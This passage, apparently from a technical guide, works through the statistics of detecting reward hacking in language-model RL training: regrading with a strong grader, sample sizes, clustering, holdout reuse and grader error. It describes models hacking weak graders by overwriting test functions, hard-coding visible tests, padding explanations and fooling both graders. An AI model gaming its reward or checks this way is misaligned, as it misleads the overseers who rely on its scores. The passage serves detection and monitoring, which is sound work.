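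NIST notes that the formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough when the expected count is only 2. With 96 responses and an alarm at 5 mismatches, the exact binomial false-positive level is 4.4% and the power is 81%. With an alarm at 6, they are 1.3% and 67%. A team that cares only about increases could use the one-sided version of the formula, where z₁ is 1.645, which gives a sample of 80. The exact power at that size, with the alarm again at 5 mismatches, is only 67%. NIST also gives a correction that adds 1/δ responses, here 20, which raises the sample from 96 to 116. With 116 responses and an alarm at 6 mismatches, the false-positive level is 3.0% and the power is 83%.

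### What the cheaper test assumes

The figure of 96 responses applies only if the team already knows the baseline. If the team has to estimate it from an equally large sample at an early checkpoint, each of the two samples needs about 270 responses, still far fewer than 1,570. A more precise baseline requires more responses at the start. Estimating a 2% rate to within half a point takes about 3,000 responses, or six checks of 500, but the team can reuse the result for every later check.

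The baseline mismatch rate also has to stay constant. If honest bugs become slightly more frequent, perhaps because the model starts to write longer programs, the rate could drift from 2% to 3% without any hacking. The false-positive rate would then rise from 4.4% to 16% for the 96-response check, and from 4.7% to 43% for the 500-response check with an alarm at 16 mismatches. A larger sample makes this problem worse because it detects small changes whatever their cause. The obvious remedy is to read the mismatches after an alarm.

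In the running example, the gap already differs from zero before any hacking starts, so testing whether it differs from zero can't show that hacking has begun. With a large enough sample, the test would always detect a difference.

The two designs also measure different things. Regrading cannot reveal a loss of accuracy if the weak grader rejects the additional wrong responses, since these earn no reward and create no mismatch. It also misses any hack that fools both graders, because the calculation treats the strong grader as correct. A team that wants to know whether the model is getting better at the task still needs the accuracy score, which it can calculate from the same strong-grader verdicts, though with a much larger error.

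### Rare hacks

A model that has just discovered an exploit may use it in one response in a thousand. If the hack rate is p, the chance of seeing no hacks in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a check finds no hacks in n responses, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and for 500 responses it gives a bound of 0.6%.

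If 0.1% of responses contain a hack, a check of 500 responses has only a 39% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 responses.

These numbers apply only if someone can recognise a hack by reading the response. In the running example, a sample of 3,000 responses would also contain about 60 mismatches from ordinary bugs, and three more would be too few to detect from the total. By the NIST formula, it would take about 156,000 responses to detect a rise from 2% to 2.1% using the counts alone. Reading about 63 mismatches to find the three that exploit the tests takes far less work, provided the exploit is visible in the code.

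The 3/n bound also assumes that the responses are independent. Suppose the exploit always works on one problem in a thousand and never on the rest. If the 3,000 responses come from 300 problems with ten responses each, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 problems allows the exploit. In that case the check would find no hacks, and the 3/n bound of 0.1% would be much lower than the data justify. For problems of this kind, the safe value of n is the number of different problems, which gives a bound of 1%.

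### Correlated responses

Verdicts on responses to the same problem are usually correlated but not identical. Let r be the correlation between two such verdicts. With m responses per problem, the variance of the overall rate is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for the same number of independent responses. Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect.

In the 30-problem example from the previous section, the correlation r is the data variance divided by the total variance, 0.12/0.21, or about 0.57. With 16 responses per problem, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.57, or about 9.6. The 480 responses therefore give about as much information about performance on problems of this kind as one response to each of 50 different problems.

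The design effect multiplies the required sample size. If the 96 regraded responses come in groups of four per problem and r is 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the team needs about 182 responses from 46 problems. Here r is the correlation between mismatches, which can differ considerably from the correlation between correct answers. A team can estimate it from earlier checks with several responses per problem. However, checks run before hacking starts contain only mismatches caused by ordinary bugs, and mismatches caused by a new exploit may cluster differently.

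Different problems can be related too. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for this grouping. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test was only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the difference was only 10%.

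Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts the noise in real evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying the names and numbers in fixed templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score varied between draws, with each problem's score averaged over 16 responses. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Scores on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74.

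Given that correlation, the formula predicts that using 10 templates instead of 100 multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. On templates that Qiu had kept out of the estimate, the measured ratio was 3.5. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Each draw of 100 used a large share of the available templates, so these draws resembled one another more than they would have with an unlimited supply. A version of the formula that accounts for this also predicted 3.5.

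The correlation was much lower on SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from 12 code repositories. Using public results from 129 coding systems, Qiu found that it was typically about 0.037 between bugs from the same repository. Even so, 40 bugs from two repositories gave scores about as precise as 26 bugs chosen at random from the whole set. Results from three earlier systems predicted this loss of precision nearly as well as results from ten, so a team may not need much old data to plan a new check.

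Error bars that ignore the groups are much too narrow. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Multiplying their width by 2.8 brought this close to 95%. Qiu also tried estimating the variation between templates from the evaluated problems, by resampling whole templates. Those intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time, because 10 templates are too few to estimate accurately how much templates differ.

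### Error bars for small samples

The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this works poorly for small samples. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 problems and a known true accuracy, then counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 problems, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

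The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but mismatch rates are close to zero, where the usual interval does much worse than average. If 2% of responses are mismatches, a sample of 100 contains none 13% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 0%. With samples of this size, the interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. It can also include negative rates.

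Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every rate that is compatible with the result, using the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely, updates this on s events in n responses to get a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and takes the middle 95%. Both need only a line or two of code, and for a check they give nearly the same answers:

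| Mismatches | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 96 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.8% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 of 96 | −0.8% to 4.9% | 0.6% to 7.3% | 0.6% to 7.3% |
| 10 of 500 | 0.8% to 3.2% | 1.1% to 3.6% | 1.1% to 3.6% |

A true mismatch rate of 7% is still just compatible with 2 mismatches in 96 responses, although the usual interval excludes it.

Neither replacement accounts for related questions. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions, the group-adjusted standard errors that Miller recommends were also too small when the sample was small. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave reliable intervals. Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller only about small samples, since both accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

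### Choosing between checkpoints

Teams also use checks to decide which checkpoint to keep, and with a small sample they can easily keep the wrong one. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The book is one practitioner's record of their own runs, not a controlled study. Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. With 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Some neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks, though the best version of the training method remained the best.

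Part of that drop is to be expected after picking a high score. With 36 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average. That checkpoint would usually score lower when the team measured it again.

Verma gives the half-width of a 95% interval for a score near 50% at several sample sizes. The last two columns below apply Miller's formula to the same sizes:

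| Questions | Half-width for one score | Detectable difference, separate questions | Detectable difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16.3 points | 33 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 20 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 6.3 points | 4.4 points |

Five hundred questions are often too few to detect a 5-point difference between two checkpoints. A true difference of that size would be significant about 35% of the time if the checkpoints answered separate questions and about 61% of the time if they answered the same ones. Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing a checkpoint and argues that this is enough to see a 5-point difference because the half-width is only 4.4 points. But the half-width describes the error in one score, and a comparison involves the errors in two.

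Comparing two training methods requires repeated runs as well as enough questions. Verma applies the same kind of formula to a standard deviation of 5 points between runs that differ only in random seed. Detecting a 5-point improvement with 80% power then takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point improvement takes 44, and a 2-point improvement takes nearly 100.

Small checks can still support some decisions. *CHART* (2026) trains search agents with 33 different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. It stops training on a harness once the model passes a threshold on a 50-question check, which has an error of about 8 points. At two checkpoints, a separate check of 150 questions led to the same decision for 32 of the 33 harnesses. The exception scored 90% on the small check and 78% on the large one. A mistake like this only ends training on one harness a little early. The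 decision is also easy when a score is far from the threshold, which is rarely true of a hack rate that has just begun to rise.

A larger sample cannot correct for a change in how a team runs its evaluation. Verma reports two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, with average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error is unlikely to produce a difference that large. Verma suspects the choice of questions, the description of the search tool, the way the program extracts answers, the checkpoint files or the search index, but has not established which is responsible.

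## Which problems the held-out set must contain

The sample sizes in the previous section assume the exploit works on the problems in the check. If it works on none of them, the hack rate on the held-out set is zero. The check of 500 responses then raises an alarm 4.7% of the time, as it would for an honest model, and grading 50,000 responses wouldn't help.

### A hack needs a loophole

A loophole often lies in the environment around a problem: the prompt, the files the model can edit and the way the grader runs the code. *SimHack* (2026) places the same LeetCode problems in two environments. In the first, the model can write its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader calls that version. In the second, the prompt asks for minimal code that passes the examples in the problem statement, and the grader accepts any program that passes them. Overwriting the test function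 earns reward only in the first environment. A team that tests the model on new problems in a locked-down copy of the training environment will therefore miss this hack.

The loophole should be open when the model answers but closed when the strong grader marks the response. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines a hack as a response that earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once the researchers remove it. When the loophole is a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer, the researchers use a stricter test, checking whether the model fails when the hint is wrong.

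Khalifa and colleagues note that mathematics problems graded by matching the final answer have no natural loophole. The model-based grader that accepted "{" did have one. A model that has learned to edit test files can't use that skill on answer-matching problems, so a clean benchmark can show only indirect damage. In their runs, some models stopped improving at the real task when hacking rose sharply, and others abandoned correct solutions they had been producing. But a plateau or decline can have many other causes, and detecting a 5-point drop in accuracy can take more than a thousand responses per checkpoint.

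A team can also plant loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to add known loopholes to any environment, along with programs that detect when a model uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for command-line tasks by leaving a solution or the held-out tests where the model can find them. These programs can count hacks without a strong grader, but they detect only the use of planted loopholes.

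Planted loopholes may catch a model that learned a different exploit, depending on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models hacked significantly more on the others. Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack, so they could easily show no hacking on a planted set that lacked the exploit they had learned.

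### Three sources of responses

The easiest responses to check are those the run has just produced in training. They contain every loophole the model is exploiting, in the proportions that affect the reward. But they can't show whether the model would hack on new problems, and the mix of problems may change between checks.

Fresh problems from the training environments have new content but the same loopholes. If the set stays fixed, scores from different checkpoints are directly comparable. The set may not reveal a hack that depends on a flaw in one training problem, such as a missing test, because the fresh problems may not share that flaw.

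An outside benchmark shows whether ability carries over to other work. It can also show whether hacking does, if the team leaves a loophole in it. Khalifa and colleagues did this with HumanEval by showing the model up to three of the tests for each problem. The share of one model's passing solutions that were hacks rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards. Models that had learned from examples containing a few hacks mostly overrode the test function in training, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the visible test values. If every test had been hidden, they could not have done this, and the benchmark could have shown only a change in accuracy.

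| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recent training responses | Hacks that earn reward now, including those tied to a single problem | Whether the model hacks on new problems |
| Fresh problems, training environments | Hacks that carry over to new problems with the same loophole | Hacks that need a flaw in a particular training problem |
| Outside benchmark, no loophole | A loss of ability | The hacks themselves |
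| Outside benchmark, loophole left open | Hacking that spreads to other settings | Hacks specific to the training environments |

### A run with an exactly known true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines all three sources in a setting where a program can compute the true reward. A 4-billion-parameter model explains the decisions of access policies, which allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can list every minimal set of features that determines a decision. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set) with recall (how much of one such set the explanation covers).

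The weak grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize citing irrelevant features as well, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The padding appeared in the training responses within the first third of each run, although the explanations did not become longer.

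After 150 steps, the team tested the first of these runs on 96 problems from four policies held out of training. The weak grader's score was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on the true reward averaged 0.871, so training on the weak grader left the true reward about 0.20 lower, three times the decline seen during the run.

The checks during training used only 8 problems, every 25 steps. The final true reward has a standard error of 0.018 on 96 problems, which implies about 0.06 on 8. A fall of 0.064 would be lost in the noise of such a check. The gap of 0.273 between the two graders would be more than four standard errors, provided it varies about as much as the true reward does. (With only four policies behind the 96 problems, the clustering correction from the previous section applies here too.)

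The team then tested the models on 80 problems from five real access policies. The hacked model still padded, with a recall of 0.965, compared with 0.800 for the model before any training. Yet it had the highest combined score of the six models tested, 0.779, while the two trained on the true reward scored 0.740 and 0.745. These differences were within the noise, but the combined score gave no sign of a problem.

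The grader was exact in this test too, so the result must come from the problems. The hacked model cited nearly every feature and still had a precision of 0.702, so roughly 70% of the features in these policies belonged to some valid reason. Padding therefore raised recall and lowered precision only a little. Reporting recall and the number of cited features separately would have revealed the padding.

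### A hack confined to one environment

A hack that works in only a few environments is also hard to detect from an average. Suppose the running example draws its problems equally from 50 environments, and the model hacks on 40% of its responses in one of them, so the average hack rate is 0.8%. In a check of 500 responses, expected mismatches rise from 10 to 14, and the pooled test with an alarm at 16 mismatches has a power of only 32%. Reaching 80% power at a similar false-positive rate would take about 2,200 responses.

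The same 500 responses include 10 from each environment. With honest bugs at 2%, three or more mismatches among 10 responses are very rare, and the chance that this happens in any of the 50 environments is 4.2%. In the hacked environment, the expected number is 4.2. A test that looks at each environment separately is far more likely to detect this hack, though it does worse on one that is spread thinly:

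| Test on 500 responses | False-positive level | Power, 40% hack rate in one environment | Power, 3% hack rate everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled: 16 or more mismatches in total | 4.7% | 32% | 98% |
| Per environment: 3 or more mismatches out of 10 in any | 4.2% | 87% | 44% |

A team can run both tests on the same graded responses, at a combined false-positive level of at most about 9%. Testing each environment separately takes far more responses when the hack is still small. Detecting a rise from 2% to 7% in the pooled rate takes 96 responses. To detect the same rise in any single environment, the team must run each of the 50 tests at a false-positive level of about 0.1%, which takes about 182 responses per environment, or 9,100 in total.

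Grouping the environments requires less evaluation than measuring each one separately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against combining different hacking mechanisms in one rate, such as fitting the visible tests and tampering with the system that runs them. A team could therefore group environments by what they let the model do, such as edit files or read tests. This helps only if the exploit works in most of the group's environments. If it works in only one of ten, the group average dilutes it again.

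### Whether a hack spreads between problems

How far a hack spreads may depend on how many training problems reward it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The network solves 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and a weak grader accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. The researchers kept this error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

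Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted responses. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When a single wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, accuracy was 84% instead of 97%, and the share ended at 16%, which is not a clear increase given the standard error of 5 points. At three times the learning rate, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points.

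This happens because all problems share the same weights. Training on a problem that accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. Under simplifying assumptions, the answer becomes more common overall if it passes more often than the model's responses do on average. A trick that works on 60% of attempts therefore becomes more common when the average pass rate is 50%, but rarer once that rate reaches 70%. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

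This suggests that a trick that works throughout the training environments will also appear on fresh problems from them. A trick that works on only a few problems may die out or survive only on those problems, in which case the training responses are the place to look for it. If the model tries a trick on a held-out problem without the loophole, both graders reject the response, so it counts as an ordinary failure and does not add to the grader gap.

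Li and colleagues used a very small model and did not test new problems, so these conclusions are an extrapolation. The suppression also depended on the learning rate, and at the two highest rates even wrong answers that passed on a single problem became more common. If these conclusions hold, sharing could explain why Zhang found no growth in false passes, which came from gaps in individual test suites, while Khalifa and colleagues found rapid growth in a trick that works everywhere. Testing this would require measuring sharing, which neither study did.

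The experiment also helps show what to repair after an alarm. From the same starting model, removing the one wrong answer that all problems shared led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing an equal number of scattered errors led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 55. The training reward stayed above 0.97 in every case, so it did not indicate which repair was better.

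### Wear on a reused set

Repeating a check on the same problems does no harm by itself, because the model never trains on them. The scores become biased when the team acts on them, such as by keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score is on average about 3.7 points too high (1.87 standard errors). With 5 checkpoints the bias is 2.3 points, and with 100 it is 5.0. When all checkpoints answer the same problems, their errors are correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the bias for 20 checkpoints to 2.6 points.

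Picking the checkpoint with the fewest mismatches has the same effect. Among 20 honest checkpoints that each average 10 mismatches in 500 responses, the lowest count will typically be about 5. Patching the weak grader to fix held-out mismatches causes a similar bias, because it closes the loopholes that happen to occur in that set, and the mismatch rate there can fall further than it does in training.

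In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large the error can become. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes chosen because they correlated with the label in both sets. It scored over 63% on the held-out set and about 50% on new data.

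Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. For each question, the program compares the averages on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out value with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal a disagreement.

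Thresholdout prevented the false 63% in the experiment, but its formal guarantee requires far more data than a held-out check has. By the paper's formula, answering 40 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 5 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Thresholdout also does not help with a faulty weak grader, because a model that hacks the grader on both sets scores equally well on both.

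*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simpler rule for machine learning competitions, where participants submit repeatedly and see their score each time. The published score changes only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. In the practical version, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two scores.

They compared the Ladder with an ordinary leaderboard under a simple attack. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. With 400 random submissions and 4,000 test labels, the combined submission would score about 57% even though the attacker knows nothing about the task. The error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas the Ladder's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number.

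Overfitting of this kind does not always happen. When Blum and Hardt recomputed a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder rule and the ordinary leaderboard gave nearly the same ranking, and the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting. The Ladder rule is suitable for choosing a checkpoint but not for raising an alarm, because the published score stays the same when the score falls. Tuning several runs against the same set also weakens the rule. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses.

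Competitions usually rely on a second, untouched set. In that competition, 3,600 examples determined the public scores and another 8,400 determined the final ranking. A training team can do the same by using one set for the regular checks and grading only the chosen checkpoint on the other. This gives an unbiased score for that checkpoint, as long as the team doesn't return to tuning after seeing it. The second set needs the same environments and loopholes as the first, because otherwise finding no problems on it will mean little.

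### Contaminated benchmarks

A model's pretraining data may include a problem set that the team has never used. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the Qwen model reproduced none of the endings word for word and answered 2% of the problems correctly.

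Scores on a contaminated benchmark can rise even when the reward carries no information. Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 went up. Part of this gain came from adapting to the prompt format, since the model already did much better without the official chat template before RL. When they trained on newly generated arithmetic problems instead, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse. A rising score on a contaminated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

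Contamination can also hide hacks. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini, which wrote their example solutions, sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct one. If a model remembers the answer to a held-out problem, its response passes both graders, and the check doesn't show what the model would do when stuck. The held-out set should therefore include problems that the model often fails.

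Recent contests reduce the risk of contamination. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on new mathematics competitions, and many models score 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME than expected from their 2025 AIME results. But each contest has few problems. *USA* (2026) uses all 33 problems of a February 2026 competition, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 9 points. Generated problems can be both new and numerous, but they still have to run in the training environments to detect hacks.

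## How accurate the checking grader is, and what its labels cost

The calculations so far assume that the strong grader's verdicts are correct. But strong graders, whether large test suites or language models, make mistakes that shift the measured hack rate. To correct for these mistakes, a team needs labels it trusts more than the grader's, and those labels cost more.

### What an imperfect grader measures

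Suppose the strong grader flags a response when it rejects something that the weak grader passed. Let h be the true hack rate, s the share of hacks that the strong grader flags, and f the share of all other responses that it flags. Then

measured hack rate = h·s + (1 − h)·f

In the running example, f is about 2% even with a perfect grader, because ordinary bugs also cause mismatches. Suppose the grader also wrongly rejects some correct programs, raising f to 3%, and catches 90% of hacks. If the true hack rate is 2%, the measured rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.7%. A check of 500 responses then flags about 24, of which only about 9 are hacks.

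A larger sample does not remove this bias. With 50,000 responses, the 95% interval would be narrow, from about 4.6% to 4.9%, but would not include the true rate. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high when fewer than 23% of responses are hacks. Above 23%, missed hacks outnumber false flags, so the measured rate is too low.

If a team knows s and f, it can solve the formula for h. The measured rate equals f + h(s − f), so

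h = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (4.7% − 3%) / 87%, or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' responses.

The correction increases the standard error. With 500 responses, the measured rate of 4.7% has a standard error of 0.95 points, and dividing by s − f, which is 0.87 here, raises it to 1.1 points. A perfect grader measuring a 2% rate would have a standard error of 0.63 points. If s − f were 0.3, the division would more than triple the standard error.

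The team usually also has to estimate s and f from responses whose true status it knows. With 50 known hacks and 200 known non-hacks, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the corrected rate. Grading unlimited further responses would lower it only to 1.4 points, because the remaining error comes almost entirely from the estimate of f. When hacks are rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into non-hacks. In this example, the variance is lowest with about 28 known non-hacks for every known hack.

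Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a grader that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones. The usual 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time.

### When the errors cancel between checkpoints

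A team that only wants to know whether hacking has increased can often skip the correction. If s and f stay the same, subtracting one checkpoint's measured rate from another's cancels the constant term f and leaves s − f times the true change. A rise in the hack rate from 2% to 5% is measured as a rise from 4.7% to 7.4%, or 2.6 points instead of 3. The extra false flags still add noise. By the NIST formula, detecting a rise from no hacking to a 3% hack rate takes about 410 responses with this grader, compared with 233 when ordinary bugs are the only source of false flags.

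The errors do not cancel if the grader's accuracy changes during the run. Suppose the model starts writing in a style that the grader often misjudges, and the false positive rate f goes from 3% to 6%. The measured rate rises from 4.7% to 7.7% even though the model hacks no more than before. It is more dangerous if the model learns to fool both graders. If the hack rate goes from 2% to 10% while s, the share of hacks that the strong grader catches, falls from 90% to 20%, the measured rate stays at 4.7%. Correcting it with the old values of s and f gives 2% at both checkpoints.

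Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large error of this kind when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the raw grades from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Mistral Large was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, with s − f (Youden's J) at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction made the comparison worse because it divides any mismatch in the error rates by J.

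Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check detects the problem in the biology case but can miss smaller ones. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Two checkpoints of one run usually have more in common than these two models. But reinforcement learning favours any response that earns reward, and a trick that fools the weak grader may also fool a similar strong one. A team can check for this by having people label some responses from a late checkpoint, including ones that the strong grader passed. Labels from the start of the run don't measure how well the grader handles exploits the model found later.

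### How much a better grader helped in one study

In the rubric experiments described in the first section, Mahmoud and colleagues compared runs that differed only in the accuracy of the training grader. Before training, they measured how often candidate graders agreed with a panel of three frontier models on individual checklist criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, which costs considerably more to run, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

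The gap between the graders widened once a model was training against them. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B on responses from the untrained model, and about seven times as many over the training runs. A grader's error rate on ordinary responses therefore understates how much a model can gain from those errors in training.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave an outside measure of quality. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader kept improving until the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference could come from the random seed.

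Hacking continued under the stronger grader. In each 25-step window, the whole panel rejected 15% to 21% of the newly credited medical criteria and 19% to 28% of the science ones, but these shares did not grow during training. The two graders also made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting a response that met only part of a criterion or inferring a claim that the response never made. A strong grader of the same general type as the weak one may therefore make fewer errors but still miss the same kinds of problems.

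The panel is not ground truth. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier.

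### Why the labels have to come from outside the run

A team needs labels because no alarm based only on the run's own records can recognise hacks, as Moya and colleagues proved (described in the first section). Adding the model's weights and probabilities to those records does not help.

Even if we know that some responses are hacks, for any accepted response there is a way to label responses as correct or wrong that fits the records but makes a monitor misjudge that response at least half the time. For the same reason, no adjustment to training based only on the records can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct responses. If the hacks and the correct responses swapped labels, the same adjustment would have the opposite effect.

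These results rest on the same assumptions as the first proof, including that the team knows nothing about which accepted responses are correct. In practice, hacks often look different from real solutions, and a monitor can use the difference. Mahmoud and colleagues found one such signal. They had the model answer 300 prompts with the checklist in view, then measured how much less likely the same answers would have been without it. Within each run, this gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all four runs. The signal needs no outside grader, so it is a useful additional warning. But the proof implies that it works only if the model's probabilities are related to real quality, and a team needs outside labels to find out whether they are.

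Labelling only some responses can make a large difference. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to a set of rules, using a weak grader that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. In another version of the training, the researchers labelled a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the labels to push the model away from hacks. This raised the share of correct responses to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they labelled every accepted response.

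### Two-stage grading

A team can combine a few expensive labels with many cheap ones. In two-stage grading, a cheap grader scores every response in the check and a trusted one also scores a random subset. The team uses the subset to estimate the cheap grader's average error, then subtracts that error from the cheap grader's overall rate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the imperfect grader above flags 4.7% of 10,000 responses. A person reads a random 500 of the 10,000 and finds 10 hacks, while the grader flagged 24 of the same 500. The grader's rate in this sample is too high by 14 in 500, or 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from 4.7% gives an estimated hack rate of 1.9%.

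Its variance is

(variance of the cheap verdicts) / N + (variance of the disagreement) / n

where N is the number of responses that only the cheap grader scores and n is the number with both verdicts. Cheap grades can make the first term very small, but only trusted labels reduce the second.

This basic version gives the cheap grader full weight, even when it is unreliable. A tuned version multiplies the cheap grader's contribution by the weight, usually between 0 and 1, that minimises the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the basic version has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For pass-or-fail labels, it shows that the tuned version has the lowest variance any such method can reach.

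The table applies their formulas to a true hack rate of 2%, with trusted labels on 500 random responses and unlimited cheap grades. Both cheap graders catch 90% of hacks.

| Method | Standard error, grader with 3% false flags | Standard error, grader with 0.5% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 0.63 points | 0.63 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.90 points | 0.41 points |
| Two-stage grading, full weight | 0.78 points | 0.37 points |
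| Two-stage grading, best weight | 0.51 points | 0.34 points |

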